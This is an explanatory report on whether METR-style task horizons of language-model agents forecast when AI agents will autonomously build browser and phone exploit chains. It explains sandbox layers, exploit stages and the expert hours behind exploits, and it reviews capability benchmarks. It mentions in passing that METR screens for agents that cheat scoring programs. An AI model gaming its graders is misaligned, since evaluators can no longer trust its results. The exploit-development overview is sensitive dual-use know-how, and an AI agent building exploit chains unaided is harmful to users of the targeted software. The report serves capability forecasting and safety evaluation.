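# Whether task-horizon growth in language-model agents predicts autonomous exploit chain development

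## What is being compared: task horizons and exploit chains

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to try next. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, grades agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. METR calls this length the time horizon, and it has been doubling every few months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

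An exploit chain is a sequence of two or more vulnerabilities that an attacker uses together to cross security boundaries that none of them crosses alone. Attackers use chains to take over browsers and phones, and building one has typically taken experts weeks or months. Task horizons and the work of building a chain are both measured in hours of skilled human labor. The horizon trend might therefore forecast when agents will build chains without help, but whether it does depends on what sort of task building a chain is.

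Agents already help develop exploit chains. The security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build a three-bug chain against Chrome in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) describes chains that Anthropic's Claude built in controlled tests.

### Why one bug rarely suffices

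A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone gain access to a system or do things in it that its makers meant to forbid. An exploit is an attack that uses a vulnerability. Security professionals distinguish zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the vendor, from n-days, which have already been disclosed or patched.

Browsers have to run code from strangers on nearly every web page. Browser makers assume that sooner or later a page will take over the part of the browser that handles it, so they confine that part in a sandbox, which an attacker needs a further vulnerability to escape. In the Chromium Blog's *Security Architecture* (2008), Google's engineers explained how they divided Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, into two main modules. The rendering engine handles the web page inside the sandbox. The browser process has the same access to the computer as the user,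 and the engineers kept it as simple as they could to leave little to attack. Mozilla's *Sandbox Architecture* describes a similar arrangement for Firefox. In Chrome's *The Chromium Chronicle #5*, Google tells developers who write code for the browser process to assume that every other process is "already compromised".

An attacker who takes over Chrome's rendering engine controls a process that should not be able to install software or read the user's private files. Chrome later added a second sandbox inside that process, around the memory of V8, its JavaScript engine. An attacker who corrupts that memory needs another vulnerability to reach the rest of the process, as the V8 team explained when it opened the new sandbox to bug bounties. In *Sandboxing V8*, the Google engineer Groß writes that an attacker then needs a V8 vulnerability, an escape from the V8 sandbox, and an escape from the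 Chrome sandbox.

Google's own bug ratings follow the same logic. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* rates a bug that allows arbitrary code execution (running instructions of the attacker's choice inside the target program) within the sandbox as high, one step below critical, the top rating. A bug that breaks out of the sandbox also rates as high, because it works only for someone who already controls the rendering process. A chain that combines the two is critical. The guidelines also list single bugs that rate as critical, such as memory corruption in the browser process that a web page can trigger, but browser makers have designed their software so that one bug is seldom enough.

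Exploit chains on phones work in much the same way, with the kernel, the operating system's privileged core, as a further target. GitHub's *One day short of a full chain* (2021) describes a route on Android from the browser, through Chrome's sandbox, to the kernel. Escaping the sandbox gives an attacker only an ordinary app's privileges, but those are what the kernel exploit requires.

Exploit chains on phones have been getting longer. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 15 zero-days in mobile operating systems in 2025, up from 9 in 2024. They use a narrower definition than usual, counting a vulnerability as a zero-day only if someone exploited it maliciously before a patch was public. They attribute part of the rise to several chains in 2025 that used three or more vulnerabilities to reach a single objective. They also saw attackers use just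 one bug to achieve a more limited goal, such as access within a single application.

Governments are the best-known customers for exploit chains. They buy from commercial surveillance vendors, which, according to Google Threat Analysis Group's *Buying Spying* (2024), sell a chain for a chosen device together with the spyware and the infrastructure to run it. Google's analysts attributed to these vendors 35 of the 72 zero-days known to have been used against Google products since mid-2014.

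### The stages of a chain

The attacker first reaches the flaw by finding an input that makes the program run the faulty code and misbehave. Often the program just crashes, which shows that the bug is real but gives the attacker very little else.

Next, the attacker turns the misbehavior into primitives, which are limited, reusable capabilities gained from a bug, such as the ability to read chosen memory. Later stages build on these primitives. In *EXPLOITBENCH*, Lee and Brumley (2026) say the hard part is getting from triggering a bug to building primitives and taking control. They criticize most tests of AI models for stopping at the crash and counting it as success. With strong enough primitives, the attacker gains arbitrary code execution, though still inside the confined process.

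Escaping the sandbox takes another vulnerability, usually in a different piece of software. The attacker must reach the new flaw, trigger it and build primitives from it, which means repeating much of the earlier work. If the aim is to control the whole device, the attacker does this once more to gain system privileges. A chain is thus a series of exploits, each of which starts from the access gained by the previous one.

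Lee and Brumley's benchmark divides the exploitation of a known V8 bug into 16 capabilities in five tiers, from running the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, and checks each with an automatic test. It runs V8 on its own, outside the browser, so an agent that demonstrated all 16 capabilities would still have to get past Chrome's outer sandbox and the operating system.

### What a time horizon measures

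An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it can complete with a stated probability, by default 50%. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and running agents on the same tasks. If an agent has a two-hour horizon, METR expects it to succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take an expert two hours.

A task horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running page of measurements, METR explicitly rejects the reading that a two-hour horizon means an agent can work unattended for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long run is also not evidence of a long horizon, because an agent can run for a week and make no progress. XBOW's six days are elapsed time, so they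 are not directly comparable with a horizon in hours.

A METR (2026) note on the limitations of the original horizon study, written by one of the study's main authors, describes the horizon as the amount of *serial* human labor that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. The word "serial" matters a good deal for exploit chains. The note treats solving a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the problems and finish in an hour. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what came before.

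### The forecast and its three targets

The forecast is of when an AI agent will autonomously build an exploit chain against a current browser or phone. The chain must start from something an outsider can deliver, such as a web page, and end with code running outside the sandbox.

In this report, an agent works autonomously if people give it a target, a goal, tools and a budget, and it then makes every decision until the exploit chain is finished. The agent may use automatic tests to check whether a stage has worked, but if a person suggests a next step or intervenes when an attempt stalls, the chain counts as assisted.

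Lee and Brumley made a similar distinction when they ran models with and without coaching during an attempt and reported the results separately. The agent's starting information also matters. An agent given an n-day and its patch doesn't have to search for a flaw, so its success is weaker evidence about chains of zero-days.

Even then, "when agents can do it" may refer to any of three dates.

The earliest date is that of the first success, when an agent completes a chain once, however many other attempts fail. Even a tiny success rate is enough if someone runs enough attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. A first success can therefore happen while the 50% horizon is still much shorter than a chain.

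The 50% horizon most directly addresses whether an agent succeeds half the time, but that success rate can hide large differences between tasks. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that builds exploit chains half the time might likewise succeed reliably against half of its targets and never against the others, in which case more attempts would help little.

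The most demanding standard is that an agent nearly always produces a chain against a browser or phone version that neither it nor the people who set it up have attacked before. According to the METR author's note, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The note also explains that nobody has measured horizons at that level because a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost none of them faulty. METR publishes 80% horizons and expects the trend at higher success rates to look similar. That is a reasonable guess, but it has not been tested for dependable chain-building.

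All three targets concern attempts to build a chain, not how often a finished chain works when someone runs it. An attacker can fail in private, on a copy of the software, and needs only one working chain, so a browser vendor has reason to worry well before agents become dependable. A company that wants an agent to test every release, however, has to wait for the last date.

### Two pictures of the work

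Take an invented chain that costs an expert 400 hours. How long a horizon does an agent need to build it?

On one view, developing a chain requires a 400-hour horizon because it takes weeks of unbroken reasoning. The expert gradually builds an understanding of the target, and an early choice, such as which bug to pursue, may turn out weeks later to have been a dead end. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) lean toward this view in *ExploitGym*, a benchmark of 898 tasks drawn from real vulnerabilities, when they describe exploitation as requiring "sustained progress over long horizons". The work also seems very similar to METR's debugging example. If this view is right, the forecaster should compare the horizon with the total labor in the chain.

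The rival view is that a chain is a series of steps, each of which ends in something the agent can test, such as whether the exploit reads the chosen memory. A verifier is an automatic test that the agent can use to check whether a stage has succeeded. A checkpoint is an intermediate result that the agent can verify and save, so that later work can restart from it. With a checkpoint after every step, the horizon has to cover only the longest step. Lee and Brumley's benchmark applies this principle by letting an agent keep its credit for any capability it has shown, so that it can develop and test primitives in isolation before chaining them. The GitHub researchers compromised the Android kernel first and then worked backwards to the browser.

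If the longest step in the 400-hour chain takes 40 hours, the horizons the two views require differ by a factor of ten, or a little over three doublings. With an assumed doubling time of four months, the dates they predict are about 13 months apart. The gap would be wider if the longest step were shorter.

METR's definition does not decide between the two views. It excludes work that people could split up and do in parallel, and the stages of a chain mostly depend on one another. But stages can depend on one another without the builder having to keep them all in mind at once, since a builder who has a working primitive may be able to forget how it was developed.

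The stepwise view depends on checkpoints that reliably show whether each step has worked and let the agent retry failed steps. An agent with a 50% chance at each of ten steps and no retries completes about one chain in a thousand. A primitive can pass its own test and still be too weak for the next stage. Someone must also choose which bugs to combine, and completing the chain may be the only way to test that choice.

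If an exploit chain is one long task, agents that can complete every stage separately should still fail at whole chains until their task horizons reach weeks. If it is a series of verifiable steps, agents should complete whole chains soon after they can complete the hardest stage.

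## Reading the measured time horizons

On METR's newest software tasks, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported this figure and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is roughly three and a half working days, well short of the weeks or months that an expert spends on an exploit chain. Before extrapolating from these results to exploit chains, it helps to know how METR measures time horizons and whether agents do as well on security tasks.

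### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks that a program can score. Sixty-six of them are single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come mostly from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are eight-hour problems in machine learning research. In one task of about an hour, the agent has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples.

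METR pays skilled professionals to do the same tasks, with the same instructions, as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to the particular project, so a task's length is closer to a new hire's time than to a specialist's. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. This excludes many attempts, since people in the original study succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

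METR then runs each agent several times on every task (about eight times in the original study, six now). An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its memory. METR also sets a token budget, which limits how many tokens (word fragments) the model may read and write in one attempt. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Its staff also look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program.

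To these results METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the agent's chance of success, h is its 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR already has t for every task, so it fits h and β to the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two divides the agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to 20.

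Suppose an invented agent has a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the agent has a 77% chance. The same sum for other lengths gives:

| Time a person needs | Agent's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 40 hours | 12% |

The agent's 80% horizon is thus about 48 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

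The longest step in the invented chain discussed earlier was 40 hours long. A 12% chance of success per attempt would be promising to anyone who needs only one success, so it matters whether that figure was measured. If the suite has no tasks that long, the 12% is extrapolated from the curve, and no one has observed an agent succeeding at that rate.

The formula assumes that every doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests that assumption on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 models. A flexible curve relating human time to difficulty predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for models than a two-minute one. Elsewhere it is close to a straight line.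 Growth from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than growth from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This complicates the early part of METR's chart more than the recent part. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, since their fit doesn't use release dates. They also replicated an earlier METR finding that the curves predict better when all models share one value of β. If β is shared, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two must double at the same pace. This somewhat supports METR's expectation that the trend is similar at higher success rates, though only within the suite's range of task lengths.

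### METR's series up to May 2026

The time horizon of OpenAI's models grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and got a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months. They calculated a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days by resampling the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitting the line each time.

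In a review of failed runs, 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. Exploit development involves many failed attempts, so this improvement gives some support to the view that the trend will carry over. However, half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. The tasks o1 failed were also harder than those GPT-4 failed, so the two sets of failures are not directly comparable.

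Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of their line than in the horizon of any one model. If a suite contains tasks that are easy for their length, all the models look better and the line moves up without getting steeper. An error that affects short and long tasks differently is more serious because it changes the slope. The team may have seen such an error when they repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark made from issues in open-source software projects. The doubling time there was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that SWE-bench's time estimates are too low for the easier tasks, which would make the early models look worse than they were and the growth look faster.

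In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks, dropping 15 and revising 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring programs had errors or agents could easily cheat. The doubling times in days are as follows, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them.

| Models included | Original suite, 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
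| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

METR did not rerun the oldest models, so the long-run figure for the new suite uses their horizons from the original suite. The choice of starting year affects the projection more than the choice of suite does. Projecting from the trend since 2019 gives a little less than two doublings of the horizon a year, compared with four from the trend since 2024.

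Individual models' horizons changed a lot between the suites. GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks and three hours and 34 minutes on the new ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The trend since 2023 got steeper because horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

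METR changed its testing software at the same time, but that made less difference. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new, while o3 went from 94 to 78. Both changes are well inside the error bars, which are wide. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in that release, had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from just under three hours to just over 12 hours.

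The chart also omits some notable releases. METR measures public models as its capacity allows and warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. The true frontier is probably somewhat ahead of the chart's highest point.

### Why the older suite ran out at 16 hours

In March 2026, METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the number literally. Two months later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its task suite.

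To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and the suite had few of those left for the best models. By the formula, two hypothetical agents with horizons of 32 and 64 hours and the same β of 0.6 as before would succeed on 70% and 81% of 12-hour tasks. Over 31 such tasks, the stronger agent would solve three or four more than the weaker one. A little luck or a couple of faulty tasks could therefore hide a doubling of the horizon or create a false one.

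Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR had timed people successfully on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Across the whole suite, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks lack a valid human time. The estimates are thus concentrated among the long tasks, where measurements would be most useful for forecasting exploit chains.

With so little data at the top, choices in the analysis start to affect the results. For example, a METR (2026) note on modelling assumptions reports a mistake in METR's use of regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Fixing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

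In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to test how much the human times alone could distort the results. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because people who fail a task would mostly have needed longer than those who succeed, and leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

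A factor of 2.3 has a fairly small effect on a forecast. It is about 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it moves a predicted date by a little over four months. An error in the doubling time is worse because its effect grows with every doubling still to come. One possible source of such an error, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out, is that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. METR would then be underestimating the length of long tasks relative to short ones, and so understating recent growth.

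### The November 2026 update

To address this, METR added harder tasks in its November 20 update, including some that it expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite and some that are more open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

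A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year. METR had already measured growth this fast in January, when its estimates for models since 2023 and for models since 2024 fell on either side of 3.6 months (about 110 days). The rate therefore doesn't indicate a new acceleration, even though the first doubling time METR published was seven months.

The level had also been roughly predicted. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a top horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her January forecast, although METR measured it on different tasks.

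METR also gave models tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

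Training is one likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

The evidence conflicts on whether agents are only behind on messy work or are also improving more slowly at it. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" using 16 features, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier half but improved at a similar rate on both halves. If that pattern holds for exploit development, a forecaster could keep METR's doubling time and start from a lower horizon.

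Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the pattern does not hold. He checks extrapolations of METR's trend against data OpenAI and Google have published about tasks inside their own companies. For September 2026, he compares an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one.

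Much of that factor of 133 comes from the extrapolation. The 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, into horizons, and not from a METR measurement. METR's own 27 hours is a 50% horizon. Dividing it by four to six, the ratio of 50% to 80% horizons found in 2025, gives an 80% horizon of roughly five to seven hours, which is still more than 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Critics have objected that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, and Naam responds to them in an addendum. The objection has some merit at an 80% success rate, because if over a fifth of the tasks were impossible at every length, no model could have an 80% horizon.

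Exploit development partly resembles METR's scored tasks, because anyone can check a finished chain by running it. But choosing which bug to pursue takes judgment, and feedback on that choice is slow, so METR's 27-hour time horizon is probably too high for that part of the work.

### Horizons on security tasks

METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, but its headline horizon combines them with software engineering and machine learning tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Forecasting exploit development therefore requires horizons measured on security tasks.

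Peters (2025) made an early attempt to apply the horizon method to security. Lyptus Research (2026) followed with a study involving ten security experts, and found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models reached about three hours with a budget of two million tokens, and longer with a larger budget. Growth in both periods was slower than METR found for general software work, which would mean that security is behind and falling further behind.

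The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates a faster rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time since late 2024. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data over about the same period. AISI uses 80% horizons, while METR's headline figures are for 50% horizons.

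AISI's estimate had fallen quickly from eight months in November 2025. The newer estimate does not depend on any single model, since leaving one out moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. After February, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both did substantially better than the trend predicted. AISI's researchers say it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

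AISI puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon on security tasks at 16 minutes. METR's two measurements of the same model's 50% horizon on its original tasks were 122 and 164 minutes, and dividing those by four to six to approximate an 80% horizon gives 20 to 41 minutes. The model's horizon was shorter on security tasks than on METR's, but by less than an order of magnitude. Both figures lie mostly in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder with length. If the same is true of AISI's tasks, some of the early doublings required little improvement in ability, and later ones may be slower.

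AISI's suite, like METR's, is weak at the longest task lengths. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Few of these six have human timings. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The upper error bars for models this strong are very large because there are hardly any failures to fit a curve to.

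### What a token cap does to a horizon

AISI capped every model at 2.5 million tokens per task because success rates without a cap are too high to calculate a horizon, and because a fixed cap keeps models from different years comparable. But the cap also changes what the horizon measures, since an agent can fail a long task either because it doesn't know how to proceed or because it runs out of tokens while making good progress. Running out of tokens explains GPT-5.5's one imperfect result among the six long tasks, since the model solved that task on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

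A capped horizon therefore underestimates what a model can do for someone willing to pay for more tokens. AISI's simple scaffold lowers the estimate further. In AISI's tests, recent models gained disproportionately from higher token limits. A fixed cap thus hides more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, so AISI's doubling time probably understates how fast uncapped ability has grown. But a cap can also exaggerate growth, because a model that learns to solve the same problems in fewer tokens will have a longer capped horizon even if it cannot solve anything new.

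Someone building an exploit chain has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens, and AISI allowed up to 100 million in its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for longer attacks. Lyptus's three hours and AISI's capped figures are best read as what agents achieve on a small token budget. Both differ from METR's 27 hours in more than subject matter, so a direct comparison would be misleading.

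### How close the suites come to a chain

None of the tasks that METR or AISI describe is an exploit chain against a current browser or phone. METR's most similar tasks are its cybersecurity tasks, which it designed, like the rest, to be self-contained and well specified. AISI's tasks are closer because agents have to find and exploit weaknesses in target systems, using skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). These tasks are also self-contained, and AISI says they cover only some of the abilities that a real attack requires.

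So a long AISI task resembles, at best, a modest stage of a chain. The 40-hour step in the invented chain would take more than three times as long as any task in AISI's suite, and the whole chain more than 30 times as long. METR's original suite reached 30 hours, still short of that step. The newest models' near-perfect scores on AISI's long tasks show that agents can reliably do up to 12 hours of this kind of work. AISI's researchers say their tasks are too short to show how sharply that reliability would fall on longer ones.

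## Estimating the expert labor in an exploit chain

To compare an exploit chain with a time horizon, a forecaster needs to know how many hours of skilled work the chain takes, but hardly anyone publishes that number. The main evidence is a set of dates from one private collection of exploits and researchers' recollections of their own projects. Most of this evidence measures elapsed time rather than hours worked, and most of it concerns single exploits.

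### The 22-day median

The largest dataset comes from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which analyzed 207 zero-day exploits that a private group had accumulated between 2002 and 2016. For 159 of them, the dataset includes the dates when a researcher found the vulnerability and when the exploit fully worked. The median gap was 22 days. Nearly a third of the exploits took a week or less, 10% took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955.

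The 22 days are calendar days. To estimate the cost of an exploit, Ablon and Bogart convert them into 15.73 working days, or about 126 hours at eight hours a day. Treating the 22 days as working days would give 176 hours, which is 40% too high.

Even the 126 hours assume that one person worked on the exploit full time from start to finish. A more general conversion is:

hours = calendar days × 5/7 × 8 × share of working time × number of people

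The factor of 5/7 removes weekends. If the developer spent only half of each workday on the exploit, 22 days would be 63 hours of labor, and if two people worked on it full time, it would be 251. RAND's dates don't show which figure is closer to the truth. Ablon and Bogart warn that developers sometimes put an exploit aside for months, until a customer wants it or an obstacle disappears, so the longest gaps probably include a lot of idle time.

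The median is also weak evidence of how long a whole chain takes. Only seven of the 207 exploits are listed as escapes from a sandbox or a hypervisor (the software that keeps virtual machines apart), and Ablon and Bogart give the need to chain several vulnerabilities as one reason some exploits took longer than the rest. They also found that the time needed to exploit memory corruption had not changed as defenses improved, but their data are old and end before Chrome added its V8 sandbox.

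Flashpoint, a security intelligence company, objected that RAND's dataset was small and closed, so nobody could check whether it was typical. Its analysts noted that a collection of 500 simple website bugs would "prove" a median of one day. In their experience, developing an exploit takes anywhere from half an hour to several weeks or longer. The objection is a good reason not to apply RAND's 22-day median to exploits in general, but it matters less for browser exploits, because about half of the exploits in RAND's collection use memory corruption, as browser attacks commonly do.

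### Finding the bug

RAND's measure of exploit development time starts only after someone has found the vulnerability. Ablon and Bogart had no dates for the search, so they asked six teams, companies and individuals involved in exploit development. One company searched for about a month on average and rarely for more than two months. Another estimated two to three weeks. Ablon and Bogart settled on 30 calendar days, or 21.45 working days, which is about 172 hours. With that estimate, finding and exploiting one vulnerability would take roughly 297 hours.

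That total leaves out the sometimes long searches that find nothing. One group told Ablon and Bogart that it had been looking at a single product for 18 months. Another team said that each of its researchers ships about four working exploits a year. With 261 working days in a year, that is 65 days, or 522 hours, per exploit. This is three-quarters higher than the 297 hours, presumably because it also covers failed searches, exploits that customers didn't want and ordinary interruptions at work. It is one team's rough average, but it is the only one of these figures that includes time spent on failed searches.

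It is debatable how much of the search for bugs belongs in a comparison with METR's horizon. METR treats finding needles in a 10-million-word haystack, like solving a thousand math problems, as work that many people could split up. Bug hunting can often be split up too. In fuzzing, a common method, a program feeds a target huge numbers of odd inputs until something crashes, and more computers can try more inputs. In an account of an iPhone exploit, Ian Beer of Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, describes the discovery of vulnerabilities as "a fairly linear function of time invested" (Beer, 2020).

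Part of the search is harder to divide among searchers, because each one first has to learn how the target works. But a month of searching probably adds much less than a month to the task's length in METR's sense. It is therefore best to count search hours separately from the hours spent on the exploit, and to exclude search hours when an agent starts from an n-day.

### One chain from start to finish

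The most useful account of a complete chain comes from Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating zero-day exploits. In 2018 the security company Ret2 Systems entered a two-bug chain against Apple's Safari browser that took full control of a Mac after one click on a link. *The Layman's Guide to Zero-Day Engineering*, a talk by Gaasedelen and a Ret2 colleague, describes the work in order.

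The team had experience with browser exploits but almost none with Safari or macOS, and had to buy a MacBook for the project. They first collected and read everything they could find about the target, then chose small parts of the software to examine. For the browser bug, they narrowed about three million lines of code to 70,000.

Fuzzing found both bugs. For the sandbox escape, Ret2 Systems (2018) got the crucial crash from less than 24 hours of fuzzing on a single laptop. Exploiting that bug was much harder than finding it. Although the bug looked simple, the finished exploit ran to about 1,300 lines of code, and the team hit two unexpected obstacles within an hour one evening. The browser bug was harder to find than to exploit. Gaasedelen thought that perhaps three people in the world could have spotted it by reading the code, but the team knew almost at once how to exploit it because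 it resembled bugs they had studied before.

Joining the two exploits was a separate job. After taking over the browser process, the team had to deliver the second exploit and start it from inside the sandbox. They also had to repair the damage from the first exploit so the program would not crash before the chain finished.

Then, to make the exploit more reliable, they built a system that ran it repeatedly and recorded each failure. They also tested the exploit on a beta version of macOS in case Apple released an update just before the contest. They never removed the main cause of failure and accepted the success rate they had. At the contest, the exploit worked only after time had run out.

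Gaasedelen gives no total time for the chain. The talk's figures for zero-day projects in general are two days for one V8 bug, two weeks or a month for others, and three and a half or even six months for some targets. Gaasedelen also says it is almost impossible to know in advance how long a project will take.

RAND's records suggest that making an exploit reliable can take longer than the rest of its development. The two slowest exploits took 2 and 2.5 years of elapsed time, and Ablon and Bogart attribute both delays to reliability problems. One of them kept working in the laboratory but failing outside it. A forecast of an agent's first success can leave out much of the labor needed to make an exploit reliable.

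Abandoned work is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in the finished exploit. STAR Labs' *Lessons From Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025), an account of a hypervisor escape, mentions three weeks spent on a primitive that the team did not use. For one person working full time, that is 120 hours, almost as much as RAND's median for an entire exploit.

### Six months on one iPhone exploit

In the best-known long project, Beer spent about half a year building an exploit that could take over an iPhone within radio range without its owner touching anything. It was the longest solo exploitation project Beer had done.

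Beer's exploit relied on a single memory-corruption bug, so it was not an exploit chain in the sense used here. Because the bug was in the part of the kernel that handles a wireless protocol, Beer did not need the usual chain of exploits to break into an app and then escape from its sandbox.

The six months include very little of the search for the flaw. Beer noticed it while idly scrolling through a list of function names that Apple had left in a test version of its software, apparently by mistake. Beer reported it to Apple in November 2019, when two laptops were already enough to show that it caused a crash. Beer spent the six months, in 2020, turning that crash into control of a phone. This fits Lee and Brumley's view that most of the difficulty comes after the crash.

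Beer does not say how many hours this took. Twenty-six weeks at 40 hours a week would be 1,040 hours, but Beer was working from a bedroom during a pandemic lockdown with young children around, so a regular 40-hour week is far from certain. At 20 hours a week the total would be 520 hours, and at 60 it would be 1,560. The exploit was also only a demonstration. Beer calls it "pretty rough around the edges" and chose not to spend another month building fully featured spying software to accompany it.

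Beer stresses that commercial suppliers employ teams of specialists and may have leaked source code or special hardware. Such a team would probably finish sooner, but not necessarily with less labor. Four people who finish in six weeks have worked 960 hours, nearly as many as one person in six months. If the four divided the job, the length to compare with METR's horizon is less than 960 hours, because only serial labor counts. It is at least the 240 hours that each of them worked, unless they could have divided the job further.

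### Specialist hours and METR's clock

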